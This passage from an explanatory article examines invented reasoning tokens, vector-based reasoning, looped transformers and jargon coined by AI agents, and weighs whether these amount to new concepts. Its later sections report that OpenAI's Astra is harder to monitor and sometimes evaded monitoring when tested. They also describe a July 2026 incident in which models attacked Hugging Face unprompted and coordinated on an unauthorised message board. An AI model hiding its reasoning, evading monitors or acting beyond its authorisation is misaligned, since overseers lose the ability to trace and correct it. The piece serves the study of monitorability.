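| Written reasoning | 89.8% | 1,522 |
| Written reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 |
| Invented tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% | 118 |
| Invented tokens, warm-up only | 88.0% | 173 |
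| Invented tokens, warm-up and reinforcement learning | 90.8% | 144 |

The full method came within 1.8 percentage points of the best result for written reasoning and used 11.6 times fewer tokens. It did slightly better than written reasoning on a test of general instructions and on questions that require combining several facts. With the larger Qwen3-32B, it reached 94.6% on MATH-500, compared with 95.0% for written reasoning. The researchers switched off the Qwen models' built-in thinking mode for all these comparisons, so the written reasoning was not necessarily the best these models can do.

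On harder problems, the method scored about one percentage point lower than written reasoning but used far fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 50.5% with 174 tokens, while written reasoning scored 51.5% with 1,382. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, it scored 24.4% with 3,438 tokens, while written reasoning scored 25.6% with 9,343.

The invented part of a reply could not exceed 128 tokens, so the AIME replies must have averaged more than 3,300 tokens of ordinary text. This suggests that the model worked through much of each problem in readable language after the closing marker. The same model scored 23.3% without further training, and the exam has only 30 problems, so the method gained about a third of a problem. The AIME result is no evidence that 64 tokens can replace written reasoning on hard mathematics.

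In these experiments, the invented tokens became useful only after the warm-up had taught the model to pack readable reasoning into them. With reinforcement learning alone, Qwen3-8B did slightly worse on MATH-500 than before training, and its score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 44.9% to 41.9%. Ramji and colleagues think a much longer run of reinforcement learning might make up for the missing warm-up.

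Even then, the benefit may not have come from the tokens. The warm-up alone produced 88.0% on MATH-500, while a rival method reached 88.6% by gradually removing all the written reasoning steps. On the multi-fact questions, the invented tokens were ahead by one point. Before reinforcement learning, then, the invented tokens had little advantage over computation in the network's layers without visible reasoning.

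### Is it a "reasoning language"?

Ramji and colleagues describe the tokens as a "reasoning language", partly because of how often the model uses each one. After reinforcement learning, token F was much more common than any other. When the researchers ranked the tokens by frequency, the frequencies fell roughly as a power law,

$$f(r) \propto r^{-a},$$

where r is a token's rank. English words follow a similar curve with a close to 1: the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, and the third about a third as often. The IBM researchers suggest that their model reuses some tokens for common concepts and reserves others for rare ones.

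But meaningless text can follow the same curve. The American psychologist George Miller showed this in 1957 with random typing. Imagine a monkey that hits 26 letter keys and a space bar with equal probability, and count whatever appears between two spaces as a word. Each extra letter makes a particular word 27 times rarer, but there are 26 times as many words of the new length. A word's frequency therefore falls with its rank approximately as

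$$f(r) \propto r^{-\log 27/\log 26} \approx r^{-1.01}.$$

This is almost exactly the pattern of English, and the monkey has no concepts to express.

Miller's explanation does not apply directly to the invented tokens, which are single units rather than words of different lengths. Reinforcement learning could also produce an uneven distribution, because a token that happens to occur in a successful attempt becomes more probable, so it occurs in more attempts and has more chances to be rewarded. A power law is also hard to distinguish from other steep curves with only 64 tokens. Token use became very uneven even in the model without a warm-up, for which the tokens were useless, though its curve looked less like a power law.

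The researchers also let Qwen3-8B write its row of invented tokens, shuffled the row, and then had the model write its answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, and the score on the multi-fact questions fell from 57.9 to 49.2. The model therefore uses the tokens, and their order affects its answers.

Ramji and colleagues call this "compelling evidence of learned compositional behavior". That goes too far, because order can matter without composition, as it does in a telephone number. The model had also never trained on shuffled rows, so some of the drop may reflect unfamiliar input. A row the model had written for a different problem would be a useful control, because it would have normal order but the wrong content.

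The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven, because the researchers shuffled whole steps and left the sentences intact. This lowered the score by 11.0 points, and shuffling individual words would probably have lowered it more.

To test for composition, a researcher would have to predict what a particular change to the tokens does. For example, if some sequence of tokens regularly appears when the model calculates a triangle's area, a researcher could copy it into the row for another problem and check whether the model now uses an area there. Ramji and colleagues leave the meaning of individual tokens to future work, so nobody yet knows whether F stands for a mathematical operation, a type of question or nothing in particular. The tokens work as a code that depends on order, but there is no evidence yet that the model reuses and combines parts of it.

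### What reinforcement learning added

During the warm-up, the model learns from readable reasoning, so its code probably starts out as a compressed form of familiar steps. Something new has a better chance of emerging during reinforcement learning, because the written reasoning is gone and the scoring model's instructions cover only the quality of the answer. Ramji and colleagues hope the tokens let the model explore "other reasoning pathways" than the ones it was shown.

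The scores show no sign of that. On MATH-500, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.8 points both with invented tokens (from 88.0% to 90.8%) and with written reasoning (from 89.8% to 92.6%). Some of the gain with invented tokens may come from better-written answers, since training adjusted those too. The comparison didn't include a model that received reinforcement learning on its answers without reasoning tokens, which would have separated the two effects.

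Reinforcement learning made the model rely more on its invented tokens. Shuffling them lowered its score by 4.2 points before this stage and 7.8 after it. Cutting the sequence off after 32 tokens lowered its score by 3.6 points before and 6.0 after. But the model with written reasoning also became more sensitive to both changes, so the increase doesn't indicate that the invented code had moved beyond human reasoning.

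Researchers could test for such a move by training a decoder after the warm-up to turn the rows into written reasoning, then applying the same decoder after reinforcement learning. If the translations got worse while the answers got better, the code would have changed in a useful way that the decoder could not translate. Researchers would then need to train a new decoder to find out whether the change was a new idea or only a new abbreviation.

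### Tokens that can be turned back into text

Some researchers have built translation into the code from the start. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present Discrete Latent Reasoning, which makes its tokens out of written reasoning:

1. Software turns a written chain of thought into a picture of the text. An encoder from DeepSeek-OCR2, a system for reading documents, compresses the picture into a short sequence of vectors.
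2. Vector quantisation replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, as in image tokenisers. The researchers add a little noise before each choice so that more entries come into use.
3. A decoder learns to rebuild the original text from the chosen entries, which puts pressure on the codebook to preserve its content.
4. A language model adds the entries to its vocabulary and learns to write them in place of the chain of thought.

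The tokens make the reasoning up to 20 times shorter. Chang and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier latent reasoning methods on five mathematics benchmarks.

Their reinforcement learning also rewards translations that are useful. The reward for an attempt is

$$r = R_{\text{ans}}(a) + \lambda_1 R_{\text{ans}}(\tilde{a}) + \lambda_2 R_{\text{format}},$$

where a is the model's own answer and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the other two terms. To get ã, the decoder turns the tokens into text, and a separate language model reads the question and this text and gives its own answer. A row of tokens that leads to the right answer but comes out as nonsense in translation will tend to earn less. The last term checks that the reply has the right format.

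This check is weakest on easy problems, which the separate model may solve without the translation. The decoder also works from the tokens' embeddings, without access to how the language model uses them, so a token could acquire a second use during reinforcement learning that never appears in the translated text. A readable translation is therefore good evidence of what a token stood for in the original written reasoning, but weaker evidence of its role in the model's own reasoning.

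Discrete Latent Reasoning is a less promising source of new concepts than the IBM method because its codebook is designed to reproduce readable text. But it shows that invented tokens need not be opaque. Developers can reward a code for being translatable, whereas the reward in Abstract Chain-of-Thought does not depend on readability.

### Passing vectors instead of words

The best-known early method for reasoning in vectors is Coconut, by Shibo Hao and colleagues. An ordinary language model uses its last-layer activations h to choose a token k, and the embedding of that token, e(k), becomes the next input. Coconut skips the choice and feeds the activations straight back in:

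$$\text{words: } x_{t+1} = e(k_t), \qquad \text{Coconut: } x_{t+1} = h_t.$$

Training starts from written reasoning and gradually replaces more of it with vectors. *Reflections on Neuralese* explains that such methods are appealing because a model can continue reasoning in the space it already uses between its layers, without being restricted to the available tokens. For example, a word problem might call for either adding or multiplying two numbers. In a written step, the model has to choose one operation, but a vector could represent a mixture of both until later steps determine which is needed.

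This freedom makes training harder. A written chain of thought provides the correct next token at every point, so the model can learn from all the points at once. Nobody knows the correct vector for an intermediate step, so training often has to calculate the vectors one after another, and small errors can build up. Reinforcement learning is also harder, because a stream of vectors has no clear steps to reward.

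### How much the vectors carry

According to Chang and colleagues, several recent analyses found that the vectors in such systems often remain very similar to one another and have only a limited effect on the answer. A channel with room for 65,536 bits conveys almost no information if it always contains nearly the same vector.

These methods also have poor accuracy. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on four sets of school mathematics problems. Chang and colleagues took these results from papers on competing methods. CODI trains its vectors to match the effects of written reasoning, and CoLaR compresses several written tokens into each vector.

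| Method | GSM8K-Aug | GSM-Hard | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 83.1% | 52.3% | 82.9% | 98.5% |
| Immediate answer | 27.4% | 9.2% | 69.4% | 86.3% |
| Coconut | 16.9% | 5.4% | 43.6% | 60.3% |
| CODI | 7.3% | 2.2% | 11.0% | 18.3% |
| CoLaR | 40.0% | 9.2% | 57.7% | 82.2% |

Coconut, using six vectors per problem, did worse on all four sets than a model trained to answer immediately. CoLaR beat that model on only one set. Better training might improve these results, and researchers with a competing method have little reason to get the best out of Coconut. Still, the gap to written reasoning is very large.

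*What is neuralese?* also observes that the benefits of reasoning in vectors remain largely theoretical. This counts against the idea that models will form richer concepts as soon as developers let them reason without words. A token or vector that barely affects the model's answer doesn't show that the model is using a new concept, however strange it looks to a person.

If a vector did make a difference, researchers could try to translate it with the method Andreas and colleagues developed for messages between networks, treating the rest of the model as the listener. The words "the subtotal is 12" would be a good translation if replacing the vector with them left the model's probabilities for every possible answer unchanged. A vector that helped with new problems but matched no phrase of reasonable length would be a candidate for an untranslatable concept.

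### Looped transformers

Models can also do more computation in vectors without passing them from one step to the next. An ordinary transformer sends its data through each layer once and then writes a token. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends the data through the same layers several times before writing a token. *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares this to climbing higher by going round the same few steps of a spiral staircase.

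Looping is attractive because running the same layers repeatedly adds computation without adding parameters. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, a 2025 paper from Google, found that a model with k layers looped L times could come close to an ordinary model with k × L layers on many reasoning tasks. For example, a 12-layer model looped four times might perform nearly as well as a 48-layer model while using about a quarter of the parameters.

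Unlike Coconut, a looped transformer still turns its activations into a token after the last loop, then feeds that token back to the first layer. The loops let the model do more computation before it produces each token.

The intermediate activations in a loop are no more a language than the activations that every transformer passes between its layers. They may well contain unfamiliar concepts, as may the layers of a model without loops, and researchers can look for these concepts in both with the same probes and sparse autoencoders. The main difference is that a model with loops can do a greater share of its reasoning between one readable token and the next.

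### The reports about OpenAI's Astra

Recurrent depth became a public controversy on 1 September 2026, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. The publication cited an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development and reported that Astra uses the technique and so reveals less of its thinking. Kahn notes that the technique affects only part of Astra's architecture.

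Hashim points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the use of recurrence when he compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's. When asked for further detail, OpenAI pointed to Pachocki's post. He said more information about the architecture would follow.

His figure, at most twice GPT-4's depth, limits how far the technique can go, but it doesn't show whether Astra loops any of its layers. Depth here means the longest chain of operations the model must carry out in order before it writes a token. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, for example, Astra could have up to 200 without any loops. It could also have 100 layers and run half of them three times, since 50 + 3 × 50 is also 200. OpenAI did not publish the number of layers when it released GPT-4, so outsiders can't use the ratio to calculate Astra's maximum depth.

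In either case, doubling the depth has a modest effect compared with written reasoning. A model that writes a thousand tokens goes through its layers a thousand times, and each token can build on the ones before it. Twice the depth might let Astra skip writing some intermediate steps, but it could not replace a chain of thought that long.

Many critics accepted that Astra's own reasoning might still be readable. According to Kahn, several safety experts worried mainly about the precedent, since other companies might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, noted that readable reasoning was one of the few ways to reconstruct an incident in July 2026 in which several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions to do so.

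OpenAI released Astra two days after the first report. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The company found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. The overview does not mention recurrence.

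OpenAI's researchers deny that the architecture caused the decline. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, who works on alignment at the company, attributed it to models becoming more intelligent. Pachocki, quoted in *Astra* (Reece, 2026), called monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction" for reasons that do not depend on architecture. Outsiders could not check this without details of the design, and *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) was still describing reports about the design as rumours on 9 September.

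The reports concern how much computation Astra does between tokens, and no one has published an analysis of what its looped activations represent, so none of this is evidence that Astra has a private language. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the decline in monitoring has more to do with what Astra writes in ordinary words than with anything it passes along in vectors.

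## Shorthand and jargon in models' written text

A model's writing can become hard to follow without any change to its architecture. Unlike the 64 invented tokens of Abstract Chain-of-Thought, the words may all be in a dictionary but have unfamiliar meanings or be combined in strange ways. Training can push a model's text away from ordinary usage. Models that exchange many messages can also develop their own conventions without further training.

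### Why training lets text drift

Early training keeps words close to their ordinary use. A model that misuses "ledger" predicts human text badly, so training corrects it. Reinforcement learning on results relaxes this pressure. A simple reward for one attempt is

$$r = R(a) - \lambda n,$$

where R(a) is the score of the final answer a, n is the number of tokens in the attempt and λ is the price of each token. The chain of thought affects this reward only through its length and the answer it leads to. If a clear chain of thought and an unreadable one produce the same answer in the same number of tokens, they earn the same reward.

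Odd words that happened to appear in successful attempts can then accumulate, because nothing in the reward removes them. Costs give the drift a direction. Suppose a full phrase takes L tokens, an abbreviation takes s, and explaining the abbreviation takes d. After k uses, the abbreviation has saved tokens if

$$k(L - s) > d.$$

If a phrase takes 12 tokens, its abbreviation takes 2 and explaining the abbreviation takes 30, the abbreviation saves tokens overall from the fourth use. A model that writes only for itself can skip the explanation, so it saves tokens from the first use.

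Networks that develop their own code do not automatically favour short messages. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Chaabouni and colleagues trained pairs of networks to communicate from scratch and found that the most frequent inputs got the longest messages. The sender was not penalised for length, and the receiver could tell long messages apart more easily. When the researchers added a length penalty, frequent inputs got short messages, just as common words tend to be short in human languages.

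Developers can slow the drift by penalising a model for moving far from its starting point or rewarding readable text. Baronchelli mentions a 2025 research agenda that divides encoded reasoning into linguistic drift, steganography (hiding a message in innocent-looking text) and "alien reasoning". Drift and steganography can express familiar ideas, so neither is evidence of a new concept.

### The negotiation agents of 2017

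Facebook's AI researchers saw language drift when they trained two agents to bargain over a small collection of books, hats and balls. Each object was worth different points to each agent, and neither could see the other's values. The agents first learned to imitate human negotiators, then practised against each other to win more points. When both agents kept learning during this practice, their messages turned into repetitive strings that scored well but read like nonsense.

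According to Baronchelli, the researchers responded by letting only one agent learn and keeping the other fixed as a model trained on human dialogue. The fixed agent could reply sensibly only to the kind of English it had learned, so the learning agent had an incentive to stay close to that English.

Facebook researchers only changed an AI's training set-up, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), but news outlets around the world reported that Facebook had shut the AI down in fear after it invented a secret language. The article says that Dhruv Batra, then a visiting scientist at Facebook, put considerable effort into correcting the story. Batra had given Fast Company the example of an agent that says "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item, a code that looks like gibberish but expresses an ordinary number.

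### What makes signals combine

Researchers had already begun to study invented codes deliberately, often with referential games. In a typical game, one agent sees an object and sends a signal that another agent uses to pick the object out of a group. SmarterArticles cites two studies from this period. Angeliki Lazaridou, Alexander Peysakhovich and Marco Baroni showed that agents in such games develop symbols that researchers can nudge towards meanings people understand. Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel found that groups of agents could develop a vocabulary and a simple syntax to coordinate their actions.

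Agents can succeed in a communication game without developing a compositional code, meaning one whose parts combine. Batra and three colleagues showed this in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge "Naturally" in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), using 64 possible objects that varied in colour, shape and style, with four options for each property. Twelve symbols are enough to describe every object if each symbol stands for one option, but an agent with enough symbols could give each object its own. The agents developed a more compositional code only when the researchers restricted both the number of symbols and the answering agent's memory.

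Passing a code on to new learners has a similar effect. In a 2008 experiment by Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith, people learned made-up words for moving coloured shapes, and each person's answers became the next person's lessons. Everyone saw only some of the words but had to name all the shapes. A learner who hasn't seen the word for a bouncing red square can guess it only if the words for other red, square or bouncing things follow a pattern. When the researchers also kept words with several meanings out of the lessons, different parts of the words came to stand for colour, shape and movement.

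Language-model agents start with English, so they rarely need to build a grammar. *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026) describes five agents that invented words for five unfamiliar objects over 200 rounds. The agents first produced many competing words, and two of the agents had no successful exchange until round 35. By the end, all five used the same word for each object. They also linked the new words to English descriptions.

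### Language mixing and illegible reasoning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known early example of drift in a model's reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it in 2025 with reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked solutions. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning became hard to read and mixed languages such as English and Chinese.

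DeepSeek began training the successor, R1, on a small set of readable examples and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The company reported that this reward slightly reduced performance. Mixing languages may therefore have helped a little, though almost any extra requirement could have had a similar effect. A bilingual reader could still recognise the words, so the mixture was not a new vocabulary.

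Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a more recent case, in which some reasoning became illegible but returned to a normal register before replies or tool calls, which are instructions to other programs, such as search engines. The switch makes sense if results shape the text, because garbled tool calls and replies are useless. It also means the models could still write ordinary English. Reasoning that a model writes for itself may drift further from ordinary English than messages between agents do, since no other agent has to understand the abbreviations.

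Some strange text seems to come from ordinary programming jargon. *晕…这年头还有说人话的AI不* (Jay, 2026) collects complaints from Chinese users that coding models, including Fable, no longer write normal Chinese. One puzzling phrase translates literally as "single leg misfires". A user traced it to the English "one leg is dead", where a "leg" is one of two parallel or backup routes through a system. An English-speaking programmer might understand the English phrase at once, but its origin is hard to recognize in the literal translation. Another phrase, "15/15 all green", probably means that all fifteen checks passed, since programming tools often mark a passed check in green.

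Grammar can also make a model's message hard to read, even if every word has its usual meaning. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) compared conversations written by leading models with paraphrases. The models overused rare word sequences, verbs made from nouns, inanimate subjects and clauses that leave out "that", as in "the plan the agent chose". Earlier research had found that such constructions are harder for people to process. The effects were smaller in essays and varied between models.

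### Emergence World

The most widely reported case of agents developing their own expressions comes from a simulated society at Emergence, an AI company in New York. The agents have jobs, memories and money, and they can vote on changes to their own constitution. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), who describe the society in *Emergence World*, argue that most tests of AI agents set separate tasks and score them within hours, although the behaviour that matters may take weeks to develop.

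According to SmarterArticles, the first season ran for 15 days with 50 agents in five worlds. The language findings come from the second, which ran for 16 days with 80 agents in eight worlds. Seven worlds each used a single model: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Medium 3.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash or Qwen 3.7 Max. The eighth mixed them. The second season introduced a central bank and a reputation system, which gave the agents more reason to talk about trust.

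Baronchelli (2026) points out in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* that nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for doing so. One agent would introduce an expression, others would adopt it, and soon they used it without explanation. Emergence ran other companies' already trained models, so these expressions probably spread through messages and memories rather than further training.

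The Guardian reported the findings on 15 September 2026. Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang and new language at King's College London, told the newspaper that the transcripts reminded him of *Finnegans Wake*. In the early days of the runs, human reviewers could not follow about 55% of messages from Gemini agents, 50% from OpenAI agents, over 40% from Claude agents and 20% from DeepSeek agents. Qwen and Mistral agents remained mostly readable.

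These percentages do not measure how much new language the agents had invented. A message can be hard to follow because it refers to an earlier conversation, and an outsider would probably have the same trouble with messages from a busy hospital ward. The high figures also date from the first days, when the agents had had little time to develop shared conventions. The clearest evidence is that the Mistral agents remained readable even though one of the best-known expressions, "the ledger remembers", came from them and appeared more than five thousand times during the experiment.

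| Expression | Agents | Meaning | Familiar equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold read | Mixed world | A check by someone with no stake in the outcome | Independent review |
| Clean null | OpenAI | A verified absence of a signal, treated as evidence | Reliable negative result |
| Name-first | Claude | Putting one's own name to a claim | Taking responsibility |
| Forge-smith | DeepSeek | An agent that builds tools for others | Toolmaker |
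| The ledger remembers | Mistral | Past actions are on record and affect reputation | "It will go on your record" |

Longer sentences are harder to decode. One Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" are independent reviewers, so three of them reviewed the paper. "Got more honest" probably means the writers corrected errors or toned down claims, but it's unclear from the sentence alone which they did.

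A DeepSeek agent wrote that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Demurrage is an existing term for a charge on holding an asset, such as a fee on idle money. To ghost someone is to ignore them without explanation. The sentence may mean that a fee on idle money, combined with the agents' shared memory of past dealings, would regulate spending in a way nobody could avoid. "Oral memory" and "valve" make this reading uncertain, and only the surrounding conversation could confirm it. The grammar is ordinary English, but the sentence is hard to understand because it piles up metaphors and lacks context.

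The agents' expressions pass some of the tests for a language. "Cold" adds a similar meaning to "cold read" and "cold hands", and Baronchelli notes that some expressions became patterns for making others. But English already has these properties, so this mostly shows that the agents could extend English. Their writing is closer to a professional dialect than to a separate language.

Emergence has published the agents' profiles, the list of tools, the constitution and other governing documents, the settings for both seasons, and interactive replays of the worlds. However, SmarterArticles reported on 23 September that the company had announced but not yet released the full transcripts of the agents' tool calls, which the language findings are based on. Without the transcripts, outsiders could not check what share of messages was unreadable or how consistently the agents used each expression.

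### Ordinary words with private meanings

Baronchelli raises the problem of agents giving private meanings to ordinary words. Readers are less likely to notice this than an unfamiliar phrase, which they can see needs explaining.

His team showed this with a guessing game in which groups of ten agents had to label six objects that had no distinguishing features. Agents based on Qwen used words such as "red" and "green", although they had no information about colour. A person who read only their messages would naturally conclude that the objects were coloured.

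The researchers then ran 20 new groups to find out whether these meanings were specific to each group. In the last 20 rounds, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63% of the time. The objects had no features, so an object in one group had no natural counterpart in another, and the researchers paired objects across groups in whatever way produced the most agreement. Even so, agents from different groups used the same word only 16% of the time, because the words had acquired their meanings from each group's history.

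This is good evidence for private meanings but not for new concepts. "Red" had become something like "object number four". No one could guess this meaning from the word, but anyone who watched a few rounds could learn it.

Names can also become part of the agents' tools. In one simulated town, an agent made CLEAN_NULL a result code in a program for grading claims. A reader who knows the general meaning of "clean null" still has to find out what the program accepts as a proper test. Agents in the simulated towns built 50 tools that others could call by name, and 29 of them were each used by at least eight of a town's ten agents. But Baronchelli and his colleagues followed newly coined names through 2.56 million messages from simulated worlds and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that most stayed local.

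Controlled experiments could show which conditions produce such conventions. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) presents GlossoGen, a platform developed by a team led by Elias Stengel-Eskin and Simon Kirby. In one scenario, an alien that communicates through sounds and colours falls ill. One agent can observe the symptoms, another knows the medicine, and the alien gets worse if the agents take too long to communicate. Researchers can repeat the task to see what shorthand develops under pressure, and introduce new agents to find out whether the shorthand is easy to learn.

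### Microsoft's warning about neuralese

Smith, Microsoft's president, warned about neuralese in December 2026 but named no agents. *What is neuralese?* quotes him as also saying that agents were beginning to seek one another out unexpectedly. Microsoft's accompanying report lists the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 among its examples.

That incident is strong evidence of unexpected coordination. Baronchelli, citing an investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR, says that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. But the names he describes were easy to decode. The RESETWATCH system recorded when the agents' environment was reset, and agents used HOLD and VETO to try to pause or block actions. The agents were writing English words rather than passing vectors to one another, so these names fit Microsoft's broad use of "neuralese"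 only if their local meanings were hard to understand.

Agents can exchange vectors when researchers design them to. Scribner cites a July 2026 study in which experimental agents that communicated without words finished tasks four times faster than agents that used text, with about 71–84% fewer tokens and up to 14.6% higher accuracy. These results explain why companies might want such systems, but they do not show that agents have started using vectors without being designed to. Faster communication also does not require new concepts, since much of the speedup could come from not having to write out familiar ones.

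Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI prohibits the company's own models from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other systems. The company's concern about oversight also applies to codes for familiar concepts. For example, an abbreviation for "delete the logs" could be dangerous even though programmers already know the idea.

### Do the coinages name anything new?

"Forge-smith" does not meet the lowest of the four grades of novelty, because English already has "toolmaker". Editors already use "cold read" for reading a text without preparation, and the term is also close in meaning to "independent review". "Name-first" and "clean null" are better candidates for unnamed concepts, because no everyday word means quite the same thing.

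"Clean null" is the most interesting of them. Suppose a town tests whether a new tax has reduced spending. Finding no change in only three accounts would show very little, but finding none after checking every account with a reliable method would be good evidence that the tax had little effect. The second result is a clean null. The term is useful because people often confuse the two results, but statisticians drew this distinction long ago and have methods for testing it.

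As far as the published definitions show, none of the decoded expressions stands for a concept that people didn't already have. The agents may still have combined familiar ideas in new ways, perhaps in the sentence about demurrage. That sentence would then be a new proposal for running an economy, which a person could probably explain in a paragraph.

However, the published expressions are a biased sample, because reporters can define only those that someone has decoded. The unexplained messages and the illegible reasoning from Fable and Mythos are better places to look for less familiar concepts.

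To search unreadable messages for concepts that humans lack, researchers could give new reviewers a glossary of the decoded expressions and the relevant earlier messages. If the reviewers could then follow 45 out of 50 messages that had seemed unreadable, only five would need further study. Researchers could rewrite those five in plain English and give the new versions to the agents that had received the originals. If the agents acted in the same way, the plain versions would have kept what mattered for that task. If the agents repeatedly did worse, even with better paraphrases, the original wording might express a distinction that the paraphrases missed. It might also just suit the model better, as may be true of odd synonyms that only models share, so researchers would still need to check whether the supposed distinction helped with new cases.

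## Matching machine representations with human concepts and words

A plain paraphrase can replace a machine's own expression only if the machine's representations overlap enough with human concepts. One influential view is that the overlap will grow, because all capable models learn about the same world. If so, codes that people can't translate should become rarer as models improve.

### The case for convergence

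In the best-known version of this view, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Pictures and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the events behind them to the objects.

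Huh and colleagues expect different models' representations to become more alike for several reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so there are fewer options for a general model. A larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions over complicated ones that fit the data equally well.

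They derive the result mathematically for an idealised world. Consider a model that learns which observations tend to occur close together. After ideal training, the similarity between its vectors for observations a and b is, apart from a constant,

$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

If barns appear in 1% of all scenes but in 4% of scenes with snow, the ratio is 4 and K is two bits. Suppose that every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, and that either identifies the event. The probabilities are then the same for pictures and sentences, so a vision model and a language model would arrive at the same similarities without sharing any data.

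Real pictures and sentences do not meet this condition. Huh and colleagues give the examples of a total solar eclipse, which words may not fully convey, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to draw. They suggest that two representations can match only to the extent that their inputs share information. Details of a film that no description mentions are not shared, so the hypothesis allows for concepts that are hard to translate.

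The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a related idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. Someone across the room from a litre of air can predict its effects on them from a few summaries, such as its temperature and pressure, without tracking each molecule. Wentworth expects many kinds of mind to settle on the same summaries because little other information matters at a distance. The argument is strongest when those minds need to predict the same things. A model that predicts the next letter of a genome and a doctor who predicts illness may need different summaries of the same DNA.

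### A measure of similarity

Researchers can't compare two networks' vectors number by number, because each network arranges its numbers in its own way. They can instead compare which items each network places close together. The measure that Huh and colleagues used, mutual nearest neighbours, is

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|A_k(i) \cap B_k(i)|}{k},$$

where A_k(i) is the set of the k items closest to item i in one network and B_k(i) is the same for the other.

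Suppose we have five captioned photographs, showing a wolf, a husky, a fox, a snowplough and a ski slope, and k is 2. The vision model places the wolf closest to the husky and the fox. The language model, which reads only the captions, places it closest to the fox and the ski slope. The models share one of the wolf's two neighbours, so the wolf scores 0.5. If the other photographs score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average across all five is 0.5.

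Random neighbours would also give a score of 0.5, since k/(n − 1) = 2/4. With 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and ten neighbours each, the score expected by chance is only about 0.01. On this kind of data, Huh and colleagues found scores of up to 0.16 between vision and language models, and better language models generally scored higher. The models clearly had something in common, but they shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. The paper leaves open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference.

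### Colours, languages and translated embeddings

Huh and colleagues compared the distances between colour words in language models with those in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances match the differences people see. The two arrangements were similar to each other and to a third, calculated from which colours occur near each other in small photographs. A model can therefore learn from text alone roughly how similar different colours look to people.

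Huh and colleagues also cite work on networks trained in different human languages, which describes each text by its similarity to other texts instead of by its raw vector. These descriptions were alike enough across networks that an encoder trained on English could work with a decoder trained on French. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found sparse autoencoder features inside single models that respond to a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar", "hjem" and "zuhause".

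Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried something harder. They translated between the vectors of different text-embedding models without any examples of the same text in both. Their system, vec2vec, learns a translator in each direction, F₁ and F₂. A second set of networks tries to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, so the translators learn to produce realistic output. Another part of the training penalises

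$$\|F_2(F_1(x)) - x\|^2,$$

the error after translating a vector x into the other space and back. The system also learns to preserve the similarities between texts.

The researchers trained vec2vec on questions and passages from Wikipedia and tested it on other texts from the same collection. They translated each vector and checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates belonged to the same text. This was true for 99% of the vectors translated from the Granite model to the GTR model. Some other high scores mean less because three of the models use the same underlying network, and their vectors matched at least 99% of the time without any translation.

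Performance was much less consistent on medical records. Granite to GTR fell to 60%, and GTR to another model, E5, reached only 1%. The correspondence the method had learned for encyclopaedic text often failed for specialised text, where unfamiliar concepts would be more likely.

Translation without examples also depends on whether each space alone contains enough information to identify the match, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out. Each space therefore needs a distinctive shape. The four corners of a square, for instance, fit onto those of another square in eight ways, and the shape doesn't determine which is right. So failure to translate is weak evidence that two models have different concepts.

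### What the measures miss

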